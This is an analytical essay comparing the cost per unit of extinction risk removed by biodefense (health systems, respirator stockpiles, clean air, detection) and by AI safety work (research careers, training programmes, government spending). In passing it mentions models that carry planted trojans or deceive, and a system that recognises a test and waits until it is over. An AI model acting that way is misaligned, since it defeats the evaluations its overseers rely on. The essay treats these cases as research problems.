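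The survey's figure for engineered pandemics is 12,500 times the lowest laboratory figure. Each method has an obvious weakness. The survey's respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophic risk. The laboratory estimate relies on a figure of one in 10,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. The power law extrapolates from attacks that mostly hurt a handful of people to one that kills more than half of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the laboratory and power-law estimates conservative because both leave out future technology, which they think is the main source of risk.

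The paper gives each pair of numbers as a range, but only the laboratory range expresses uncertainty about a single risk. The survey's two numbers are for natural and engineered pandemics, and the power law's are for terrorism and war. Both risks in each pair can happen, so adding them gives the total, which is 20,500 microdooms for the survey and 190 for the power law.

### What $250 billion buys

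Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their programme from the World Bank, which had estimated that raising every country's human and animal health systems to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They estimated that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but guessed that it would cut extinction risk by only 1%, because someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical care.

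They divided the cost by the life-years that the programme would save in expectation. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for about a million years, extinction would cost 10 quadrillion life-years. The survey's 2% risk gives:

**2% × 10 quadrillion life-years × 1% = 2 trillion life-years saved**

**$250 billion ÷ 2 trillion = 12.5 cents per life-year**

The survey's 0.05% estimate for natural pandemics gives $5 per life-year by the same method. The power law gives $18 to $50, and the laboratory estimate gives $31 to $1,600.

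For comparison, Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same $250 billion to smaller attacks. There might be 100 incidents in a century that kill up to ten people each, and reducing that risk would cost $25 million or more per life-year saved. There might also be one disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people, for which the cost would be $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year saved. They concluded that work on extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity.

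This comparison understates the benefits of ordinary biosecurity because it leaves out natural pandemics, the main reason to improve health systems. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. If the programme prevented a fifth of the deaths from one such pandemic per century, it would save 10 million lives, or 500 million life-years at fifty years each. The cost would be $500 per life-year, far below the cost for smaller attacks and within the laboratory estimate's range for extinction.

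The result also depends heavily on counting distant generations. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits and costs by 1% to 5% a year, the survey's figures gave $770 to $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that rich countries commonly accept for healthcare. The other two estimates gave $110,000 to $16 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that, on those two estimates, a government with a short time horizon would get better value from ordinary healthcare.

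The programme looks much less cost-effective per basis point of extinction risk than per life-year. Using the survey's 2% risk estimate, it removes two basis points for $250 billion, or $125 billion each. That is about six times Cotra's figure for the last dollar, and the other two risk estimates give even higher prices. The programme seems cheap per life-year only because each basis point is counted as a trillion future life-years.

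### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad argues that humanity will probably not survive for most of those years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), published in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he distinguishes the risk in one century from the cumulative risk over all of them. If we avoid extinction in this century, we still face the risks of every later century. So cutting this century's risk by one in a million raises the chance that humanity lives out its full span by less than one in a million.

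Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to last about five centuries, and with ten billion people alive, each century contains a trillion life-years. Preventing extinction now saves about 5 trillion life-years instead of 10 quadrillion. On these terms, the gain from a measure that works only in this century is:

**life-years gained = 1 trillion × cut in this century's risk ÷ total risk per century**

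Under the survey's 2% estimate, the $250 billion programme cuts this century's risk by 0.02 percentage points. Dividing that by 20% gives one in a thousand, so the programme saves a billion life-years at $250 each, 2,000 times the original cost per life-year. If the programme also cut biological risk by 1% in every future century, the cost per life-year would be about $50. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie budgeted for only one century of protection, so $250 is the fairer figure.

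| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | If total risk is 20% per century | If total risk is 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The survey row differs from Thorstad's own table for two reasons. He copied the survey's lower figure as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, which made his highest costs ten times too low. Biological risk also can't be 2% when total risk is 1%, so the best case in the last column uses 1%.

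Thorstad compares these prices with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Only the survey's larger figure gives a lower cost than that, and only if total risk is low. He adds that the future population may be much smaller than ten billion because birth rates are falling. One projection he cites gives at most 30 billion future births in total, about 1/3,000 of the lives assumed in the original calculation.

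The main reply is that risk may not stay high. If humanity gets through a dangerous period and then becomes very safe, perhaps because it has spread to other stars or built AI systems that protect it, preventing extinction now saves nearly the whole future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes a 10% chance that such safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise survive long enough to reach it. Together these make the future worth a hundredth of its full value. Applied to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, that would raise the survey's lowest cost estimate from 12.5 cents to $12.50, which is still more cost-effective than global health. The power law estimates would rise to between $1,800 and $5,000, making them less cost-effective than global health.

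The reply therefore supports the estimate only for people who already think the biological risk is fairly high or who believe in a much larger future. The reply does cite such a future, with 10<sup>52</sup> people or even infinitely many. One commenter objected that if one option has infinite expected value, every option does, since each leaves some chance of an infinite future. Another pointed out that the argument now depends on technology that could remove nearly all other risks, and that many funders find this harder to believe than the original argument.

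Thorstad mostly sets aside the possibility that risk will fall sharply, and nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is. Even a small probability would change his result a great deal, because a 1% chance of the full 10 quadrillion life-years gives 20 times as many expected life-years as the 5 trillion in his high-risk case.

A donor choosing between AI safety and biosecurity can avoid most of this dispute, because both fields try to reduce risk in the near future, so the value of surviving cancels out of the comparison. Thorstad's objection therefore matters much more for the choice between existential risk and global health. The comparison with AI safety depends mainly on the cost per basis point of risk reduction, and $125 billion would make biodefense a very poor buy. But few current biodefense funders plan to spend the money on general health systems.

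### Four layers of defense

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie described a plan that depends much less on medical care in the first months of a pandemic. Wiblin said Snyder-Beattie's team believes the plan can cut the worst biological risks by at least half. In 2017, Snyder-Beattie and Millett had assumed a 1% reduction from better health systems. Much of this fiftyfold difference comes from a change of method, but both numbers are judgements.

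People in the field call the approach defense in depth. It has four parts:

- protective equipment, especially respirators
- buildings with clean air, where people can safely take their equipment off
- detection that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance
- rapid medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs

The equipment, the buildings and the early warning are supposed to keep society running until the medical countermeasures arrive.

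Advocates of biodefense think it is tractable because there are countless possible pathogens but only a few routes into the body. A vaccine has to match its target, so an attacker can choose a pathogen for which no vaccine exists. Snyder-Beattie estimates that stockpiling a vaccine against one disease may cost a country 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as it would cost an attacker to make the pathogen. But filters stop particles whatever they contain, and walls block all pathogens. He considers the lungs the weakest point because their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, which ordinary goggles or visors can cover.

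Protecting a crowded city is still much harder than protecting one careful person with a good mask, so advocates prefer simple measures that a government could put in place for millions of people within weeks.

For clean air, Snyder-Beattie's main emergency option is glycol vapour, which theatres use in fog machines. Experiments in the 1940s found it could reduce airborne pathogens about 10,000-fold in a closed space. He expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, because air moves in and out. He also wants more studies of long exposure. Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne pathogens but barely penetrates skin, could run in occupied rooms all year, but he doubts anyone could install it everywhere within two years. According to Longterm Wiki, the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity published a 266-page study of far-UVC in 2025 with a favourable cost-benefit analysis.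 That kind of analysis can't give a price per basis point unless it also shows how much of the benefit comes from the worst pandemics.

Metagenomic sequencing can detect unknown pathogens because it reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one disease. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's programme funds, sequences wastewater from more than 20 American sites. In August 2025, he expected that by the end of the year the project could detect a new virus before 1% of a population had caught it. He called that "quite late", although it could be very valuable against a disease that spreads for years without symptoms.

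The value of detection depends on how much time it gains. A laboratory needs roughly ten times as much sequencing to notice a virus at 0.1% instead of 1%. If infections double every three days, the earlier detection gains about ten days. Another tenfold increase in sequencing would gain only ten more, so the cost of each extra day rises quickly. The value of each day also depends on the other layers of defense, because a warning achieves little if nobody has respirators to hand out.

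Cotra based her last-dollar estimate on a project to develop rapid countermeasures. Such countermeasures depend on the other layers of defense, since a vaccine that arrives in three months helps only if enough people are still alive and working to make and distribute it.

### A respirator stockpile, worked through

Elastomeric respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters, are the easiest of these measures to cost because they are already on sale. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable respirators are needed in the Strategic National Stockpile* (2025) notes that the American government mostly stores disposable masks, and that manufacturers can take months to increase supply in an emergency. The government had about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022, enough to give 50 million essential workers one a day for about 11 days.

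*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) cites Gryphon Scientific's recommendation of 58 million respirators, enough to protect America's essential workers for 150 days, allowing for loss and damage. Snyder-Beattie suggests 30 million for people who would have to leave home during a catastrophe.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a price of $20 to $40 per reusable respirator. Walker and colleagues allow about $50. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could reduce the price to $10 with cheaper silicone, a simpler design and larger orders.

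The yearly cost of a respirator depends on how long it lasts. The Federation of American Scientists gives a shelf life of ten years for the mask and five for the filters, and estimates a cost of about $3 per worker per year. That equals the cost of a $30 respirator spread over ten years, so the estimate seems to leave out replacing the filters after five. Snyder-Beattie says current tests suggest a shelf life of 20 years, though he would like more testing. A $10 respirator that lasted that long would cost 50 cents per worker per year.

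A supply of 58 million respirators would cost about $3.5 billion over 20 years according to the Federation's figures, and 30 million would cost $300 million according to Snyder-Beattie's. Neither total includes powered respirators, which cost much more and which some workers would need because of beards or other problems with fit. Gryphon Scientific recommends that powered respirators make up a tenth of government stockpiles.

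Snyder-Beattie says a good elastomeric respirator removes 99% of the particles a wearer would otherwise breathe in, a protection factor of 100, and fits about 90% of faces without training. Its effect on infections also depends on behaviour. Someone who wears the respirator for 95% of the time they are exposed still breathes in about 6% of the particles, which lowers the protection factor to 17. Most of that 6% comes from the time without the respirator. If the air is 30 times cleaner in the places where they take it off, the factor rises to about 90. Estimating respirators and clean buildings separately therefore understates their combined value.

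Workers may also refuse to wear reusable respirators. In a 2021 survey reported at the Johns Hopkins meeting, about half of healthcare workers preferred them to N95s, and the most common complaint was difficulty communicating. People would probably tolerate more discomfort in a deadlier pandemic, but nobody has tested that.

These inputs give the cost of the stockpile and some idea of how much it protects each worker. To convert them into basis points, an analyst also needs the size of the risk and a guess at the share of it that the stockpile removes. The biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from biological causes by 2100 at about 1%, or about 25 basis points over 20 years if the risk is spread evenly. The superforecasters' estimate comes to about 0.3 basis points over the same period.

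For the share removed, suppose that respirators could block the main route of infection in half of the dangerous scenarios. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that they reach the workers in time and that people wear them properly. Finally, suppose a 10% chance that these workers' survival decides whether humanity recovers. This last number has to allow for the fact that the stockpile covers only one country. Multiplying the three gives 2.5%. If there is also an 80% chance that nobody else would have bought the stockpile, the calculation looks like this:

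| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 58 million | 30 million | Planning estimates |
| Cost per worker per year | $3 | $0.50 | Current prices and shelf life; hoped-for price and longer life |
| Cost over 20 years | $3.5 billion | $300 million | Calculated |
| Biological extinction risk over 20 years | 0.3 basis points | 25 basis points | Forecasts, spread evenly |
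| Share of risk removed | 2.5% | 2.5% | Guess |
| Chance the spending is additional | 80% | 80% | Guess |
| Risk removed | 0.006 basis points | 0.5 basis points | Calculated |
| Cost per basis point | $580 billion | $600 million | Calculated |

The optimistic price falls within the range where Zhang was undecided, and the pessimistic one, almost a thousand times higher, is 29 times Cotra's last-dollar figure. Disagreement about the respirators explains a factor of 12 in that gap, and disagreement about the size of the risk explains a factor of more than 80. The table understates the uncertainty because both columns use the same guess for the share of the risk removed. If the respirators were ten times as likely to decide the outcome, or a tenth as likely, both prices would change by a factor of ten.

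More laboratory tests would therefore do little to narrow the estimated cost per basis point. They could show whether a mask lasts ten years or twenty, which changes the estimate by a factor of two. An analyst would learn more by studying how a society fails when essential workers stay home, and how many of those workers it needs to keep water and power running.

The next dollar may also do more or less good than the average one. Walker and colleagues recommend starting with 200,000 respirators for about $10 million, which would cover many of the hospital workers at greatest risk. If the benefit of protecting one worker doesn't depend on how many others are protected, those first respirators are the best value. But a power station may shut down if half its staff stay away, so respirators for its workers might achieve little until there are enough for most of them.

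A government can justify buying the stockpile without resolving these uncertainties. Extrapolating from history, the Federation of American Scientists puts the chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more. At $10 million per life, the $3.5 billion stockpile would be worth its cost if it saved about 8,800 lives in that pandemic at a 4% probability, or 3,200 at 11%. Both figures are less than one in 5,000 essential workers. This calculation is much more reliable than the price per basis point because it doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk.

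### Prevention or biodefense?

Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A". In August 2025 most of his programme's budget went to it, including work on DNA synthesis screening, safeguards on AI models and agreements among scientists not to create mirror bacteria.

Preventive work can be very cheap. Millett and Snyder-Beattie pointed out in 2017 that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation enforcing the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. If governments spent $77 million a year on the biological convention for a century, the extra work would have to remove only about 0.03% of the extinction risk to be as cost-effective as the $250 billion health programme.

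The effects of prevention are even harder to observe than those of biodefense, so estimates of its cost-effectiveness can be very generous. Snyder-Beattie thinks the growing agreement among scientists has cut the risk from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four. He had put the chance that they would cause human extinction at 1–2%, and now puts it at perhaps 0.25%. A fall from 1% to 0.25% is 75 basis points. If the whole effort had cost a hypothetical $100 million, each basis point would have cost $1.3 million, about a quarter of the SoGive review's lower limit. One exceptional project could beat that average, but the 75 basis points are one funder's opinion, and nobody has made mirror bacteria.

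Advocates of biodefense often argue that prevention fails if even one attack succeeds. How much this matters depends on the number of serious attempts. If there is one attempt in a century with a 5% chance of success, halving that chance lowers the century's risk from 5% to 2.5%. If there are 100 such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, and halving each attempt's chance of success lowers the overall chance only to 92%. Prevention alone therefore becomes less effective if AI greatly increases the number of capable attackers. The historical data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use include about one bioterrorism incident a year, counting hoaxes and threats, and almost none of these incidents killed anyone.

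Biodefense has a similar problem, because the defenses must hold in every dangerous pandemic, but they can still help if they partly fail. A stockpile that reaches half of a country's workers still protects that half, and people can improve their defenses after a first, smaller outbreak. Respirators and clean air also work against natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, while DNA screening does little or nothing against them.

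Prevention and biodefense also work well together. If prevention stops 90% of attempts and biodefense stops 90% of the resulting pandemics from becoming catastrophes, only 1% of attempts cause a catastrophe, provided that the same attackers don't defeat both. But each reduces the other's marginal value. If prevention halved the risk that the respirators protect against, the same stockpile would remove half as many basis points, and the optimistic cost per basis point would double to $1.2 billion.

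## How is the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work estimated?

AI safety has no product like a respirator, which has a price and can be tested in a laboratory to see how many particles it stops. A donor with $1 million can pay for a few years of research, a training course or a policy team, but can't buy a measured amount of protection against misaligned AI.

People also disagree about how the spending would lower the risk. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that removes 90% of a certain kind of deception in current models. The method prevents a catastrophe only if it still works in far more capable systems, the leading developers use it, and that kind of deception would otherwise have caused the catastrophe. If the chances of these three conditions are 20%, 50% and 25% (invented numbers), the method removes about 2% of the risk. Someone who expects advanced systems to evade the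 method might put the first chance at 1%, which makes the estimate twenty times smaller. Policy work similarly depends on whether legislators act and whether the rules are enforced. Some work may even raise the risk, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Analysts have mostly avoided estimating each step between spending and reduced risk. Some guess what the whole field will achieve and use that to calculate the value of one more dollar. Others measure research output instead of risk reduction, and economists ask how much a society should be willing to pay to reduce the risk.

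### Starting from the whole field

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AI safety with foods such as mushrooms that need little sunlight and could feed people if a nuclear war darkened the sky. Their AI model draws on earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, and its main inputs are:

| Input | Average | Middle 90% of the range |
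|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers by the time AI becomes dangerous | 500 | 90–1,000 |
| Share of AI risk averted by doubling their work | 3% | 0.1–10% |
| Researchers eventually gained for each one added now | 2.3 | 0.75–5 |
| Cost of one researcher's career | $6 million | $3–10 million |

The model also includes an existential risk from AI of about 5.4%, which is a weighted average of two estimates. Two-thirds of the weight goes to an estimate of about 4.2%, which is AI's 26% share of a 16% total existential risk over a century. The other third goes to a direct estimate of 8% for AI.

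If 500 extra researchers avert 3% of that risk, each averts 0.006% of it on average. The model assumes logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of the work averts the same share, so the first researcher added averts about 1.4 times the average. Multiplying this by 2.3 to account for the others who follow gives 0.019% of a 5.4% risk, or about ten microdooms for $6 million. That is roughly $600,000 per microdoom, or $60 million per basis point.

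Denkenberger and colleagues drew the inputs at random thousands of times instead of using only averages. The middle 90% of their results range from about $100,000 to $50 million per microdoom. A forum comment from the summer of 2026 gives the median as $2.5 million, or about $300 per present life. The median is higher than the $600,000 figure because a few very favourable draws raise the average amount of risk removed.

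The comment appears under *Introducing Impact List*, a post about Elliot Olds's website, which ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Denkenberger almost certainly wrote it, since the commenter refers to the papers' calculations as his own and to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on resilient foods, as "we". He was replying to an analysis dated 25 July 2026, so he wrote the comment on that day or later. He notes that Olds's site uses $1.2 million per microprobability, another name for a microdoom, and says this agrees well with his median.

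The agreement is weak evidence. Olds relies heavily on language models to combine existing estimates, many of them from effective altruism, so both numbers may depend on the same guesses. The most important guess, the 3%, could be anywhere in a hundredfold range and isn't based on a measured effect of safety research.

The $2.5 million figure also assumes a particular level of total spending. The paper estimates the effect of an additional dollar after $3 billion has been spent, which is the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. With logarithmic returns, the cost per microdoom rises in proportion to total spending. Coefficient Giving has already committed more than $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026. If the field spends $30 billion before dangerous systems arrive, the median cost rises to $25 million per microdoom. In a comment, Denkenberger accepts that the total will be far above $3 billion,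 but he thinks the ranking of causes has changed little because nuclear and pandemic risks have also grown.

In the two versions of the model, the 100-millionth dollar for resilient foods did three to six times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety, with 84% and 93% confidence that food was better. Much of this advantage comes from comparing the fields at different levels of spending, $100 million for food and $3 billion for AI safety. If spending on AI safety were also at $100 million, its next dollar would do 30 times as much good as at $3 billion, and AI safety would rank above food. The version that favoured food more strongly relied partly on a survey that only eight of 32 researchers answered, and four of those eight were affiliated with ALLFED.

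A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, found a similar advantage for preparing to live without electricity. They had to make four inputs pessimistic at once to reverse this result in one version of the model, and seven in the other. They still concluded that AI safety deserves more money in total. Both can be true because an extra dollar can do the most good in a small field, even if that field runs out of good opportunities long before a large one does.

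### Counting research instead of risk

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models of programmes that try to bring people into the field. The models don't estimate risk at all. They count quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), where one QARY is a year's work by a machine-learning scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI models with specially designed inputs. For each participant:

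**QARYs = role × ability × sum over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in the field)**

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) with the programme minus the number without it.

The simplest case is a grant of $500,000 that moves a talented scientist from irrelevant work to one year of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. The Center gives this scientist an ability of 10 and trojan research a relevance of 10, which makes 100 QARYs. Discounting and the other adjustments lower that to 84, or about 170 per $1 million. Most of the other programmes looked better:

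| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

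The social event did best because it cost about $15 per person and attracted professors. The model assumes that attending shifts each guest's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. These shifts add up to 150 QARYs across many careers, but nobody had measured whether the guests' research changed.

The results also depend on when research is assumed to be most useful. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay, because people who enter a young field early can shape it. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, as AI systems come to resemble the dangerous ones, would value work done eight years from now, relative to work today, about 26 times as highly as the Center did. That would greatly raise the estimated cost-effectiveness of the student programmes, whose participants do most of their research later.

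*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which covers the student half of the project, says that most of the assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". The Center offered the models as a starting point for discussion. They are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for ranking programmes.

To compare QARYs with biosecurity, an analyst has to convert them into reductions in risk. The Center did not do this, but Denkenberger's inputs give a rough conversion rate. If 500 careers avert 3% of a 5.4% risk, they avert about 1,600 microdooms. If each career lasts 20 years, that is 0.16 microdooms per researcher per year. If the Center's talented scientist is typical of these researchers, 84 QARYs are worth 0.16 microdooms, and the scientist costs about $3.1 million per microdoom averted.

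At the same rate, the social event costs $18,000 per microdoom, or $1.8 million per basis point. That is a third of the SoGive review's lower limit, which is the cost per basis point at which spending all the field's money would eliminate all existential risk. A single $5,200 event could be that cost-effective, since it would remove only 0.3 microdooms, but its cost-effectiveness is almost no guide to what the next $100 million would achieve.

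There is now more evidence about what influences people's careers, but still none that links those careers to changes in risk. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal, describes surveys by the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of programme. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people, most of whom worked or seemed likely to work on catastrophic risks, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme the team was funding among their top four influences, and a quarter named a university group.

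These answers suggest that programmes can change careers. But the survey reached people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it can't show how many participants drifted away or how many would have entered anyway. Bergal recalls thinking in 2021 that her team had several times, perhaps ten times, the impact of the team funding technical research. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research are much better, and says she has no rigorous way to compare the two.

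### What should a society pay?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of the lives at stake. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American who can consume income or spend some of it on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The best amount satisfies:

**spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life**

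The elasticity is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000 a year. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the formula gives recommended spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model lets the effect of spending diminish:

**remaining risk = initial risk × (1 − φ + φe<sup>−αx</sup>)**

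Here φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, x is spending and α is how well the spending works. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

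Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, in which the recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These estimates give no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

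In the baseline, spending a year's GDP (about $31 trillion) removes half of the 5,000 microdooms of removable risk. Even at the start, when spending is most effective, removing one microdoom costs about $9 billion, 3,600 times Denkenberger's median estimate.

At that price, the baseline programme shouldn't be worth starting, because removing a microdoom is worth only about $3.4 billion to Americans if each life is valued at $10 million. Jones's own figures show the same problem. By those figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.6 years of GDP.

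The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes spending look ten times as worthwhile as it should. If both are measured in years, the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero, and the 1.8% from the short formula becomes 0.18% a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year. The average across the simulations would also fall.

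AI safety could still be very cost-effective for a government. At $2.5 million per microdoom, the benefit to Americans would be more than a thousand times the cost. Whether it is that cost-effective depends on how well the spending works. Jones did not estimate this from safety research, but chose a value that seemed plausible and then varied it widely.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year even if the risk is about 1%, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes a good outcome certain, so their figure is the value of a guarantee that nobody can offer.

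A donor can also object to the government's figure of $10 million per life. Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who uses the government's figure might pay 2,000 times too much. At $5,000 per life, and counting only people now alive, a donor should pay at most about $42 million per microdoom. Denkenberger's median is well below that limit, while Jones's baseline price is more than 200 times the limit.

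Impatient_Longtermist (2025) cited Jones's paper in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to argue that AI safety spending should be over a thousand times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). A New York Times column, reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, compared Jones's $300 billion with global spending of a little over $100 million in 2024. That spending figure seems too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year, but the gap is still enormous. The gap between actual spending and what a government might justify by its usual standards doesn't show that a donor's next dollar does more good in AI safety than elsewhere.

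The approach makes more sense for officials, who already use those standards. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argued before Jones that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes without appealing to distant generations.

### Does safety work succeed?

| Estimate | Per microdoom | Per basis point |
|---|---|---|
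| Social event, converted from QARYs | $18,000 | $1.8 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, average inputs | $600,000 | $60 million |
| Olds | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, median | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| Talented scientist, converted from QARYs | $3.1 million | $310 million |
| Jones, first dollar of the baseline | $9 billion | $900 billion |

The highest price is 500,000 times the lowest. Differing estimates of AI risk explain little of this gap, since Denkenberger's is only about five times Jones's. Most of it comes from assumptions about what the work achieves, and the assumptions in these models are not based on tests of safety methods.

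The case for tractability is probably strongest for misuse. In the 2025 survey, biosecurity experts forecast that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders would together remove most of the epidemic risk added by AI. This forecast covers only the misuse of AI to cause epidemics.

For misaligned AI, even a successful experiment supports only one step in a cost-effectiveness estimate, by showing that a method changes the behaviour of today's models. The estimate also depends on whether the method would work on a system that could recognise the test and wait until it was over, and on whether a developer in a hurry would use it, neither of which the experiment can show.

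*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows how large the estimated benefits can be when a model assumes that safety research works. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received while the company was developing its most advanced system.

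A fall of 24 percentage points is 2,400 basis points, far more than any estimate for biodefense. But Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk. The model assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, which sceptics doubt. Even if the research succeeds, extra spending on it might add little, because safety knowledge can also grow without dedicated computing power.

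Analysts therefore have no good basis for preferring 3% to 0.3% as the effect of doubling the field's work. A lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with catastrophic risk, where nobody can specify the probabilities as an insurer would. The lecture still defends cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. A donor can at least use the calculation to see how effective AI safety work must be to beat global health. At 0.3%, Denkenberger's median price would be $25 million per microdoom, which still beats global health, but at 0.1% it would be $75 million, which doesn't.

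### Work that backfires

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which may help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share of safety research has little downside, even before anyone knows how well it works, unless the research also speeds up capabilities. Outsiders may struggle to tell which safety research does this.

Training programmes carry a similar risk. The Coefficient Giving survey included employees of AI companies, who could lower or raise risk depending on the work they do there. Bergal acknowledges that such programmes can do harm, but expects the good to outweigh it when thoughtful, well-informed people run them.

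Competition can also make a helpful measure harmful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on the size of the market. When the prize is large enough, companies race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. A grant or subsidy that frees up a company's own money could therefore do good or harm, depending on the market.

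Denkenberger and colleagues left harmful outcomes out of their comparison because they saw no obvious reason why these would affect one cause more than the other. Yet their food model deducts up to 10% for moral hazard, the chance that a backup food supply makes governments less careful about nuclear war, and the AI model has no such deduction. Adding one could greatly raise the estimated cost of AI safety work. If a quarter of grants each did as much harm as each of the others did good, the net benefit would halve and the median cost would double to $5 million per microdoom. If 45% did harm, the cost would be $25 million, ten times the original estimate, and above 50% the grants would do more harm than good overall.

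A stockpile of respirators has fewer ways to do harm, so leaving this possibility out of both estimates probably flatters AI safety.

### What if AI systems do the research?

Denkenberger's model and the Center for AI Safety's models all assume that people do the research. That assumption would no longer hold if AI systems could do the research, and they already help produce estimates like these. Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked all the output himself.

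Olds asked Claude and a GPT model to evaluate ALLFED. The models marked down its food trials in the near-term estimate because only its policy work had an evaluation, but marked down its other work in the long-term estimate because only the trials had one. Denkenberger noticed the inconsistency. These examples suggest that AI can make analysis much cheaper, but that people still have to check it. They are little evidence of whether AI can discover how to make more powerful AI safe.

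If the price of a career's worth of safety research fell from $6 million to $600,000, the cost of removing a microdoom would stay the same, assuming logarithmic returns and unchanged total spending. Each dollar would buy ten times as much research, but because everyone else's money would too, each piece of research would do a tenth as much good.

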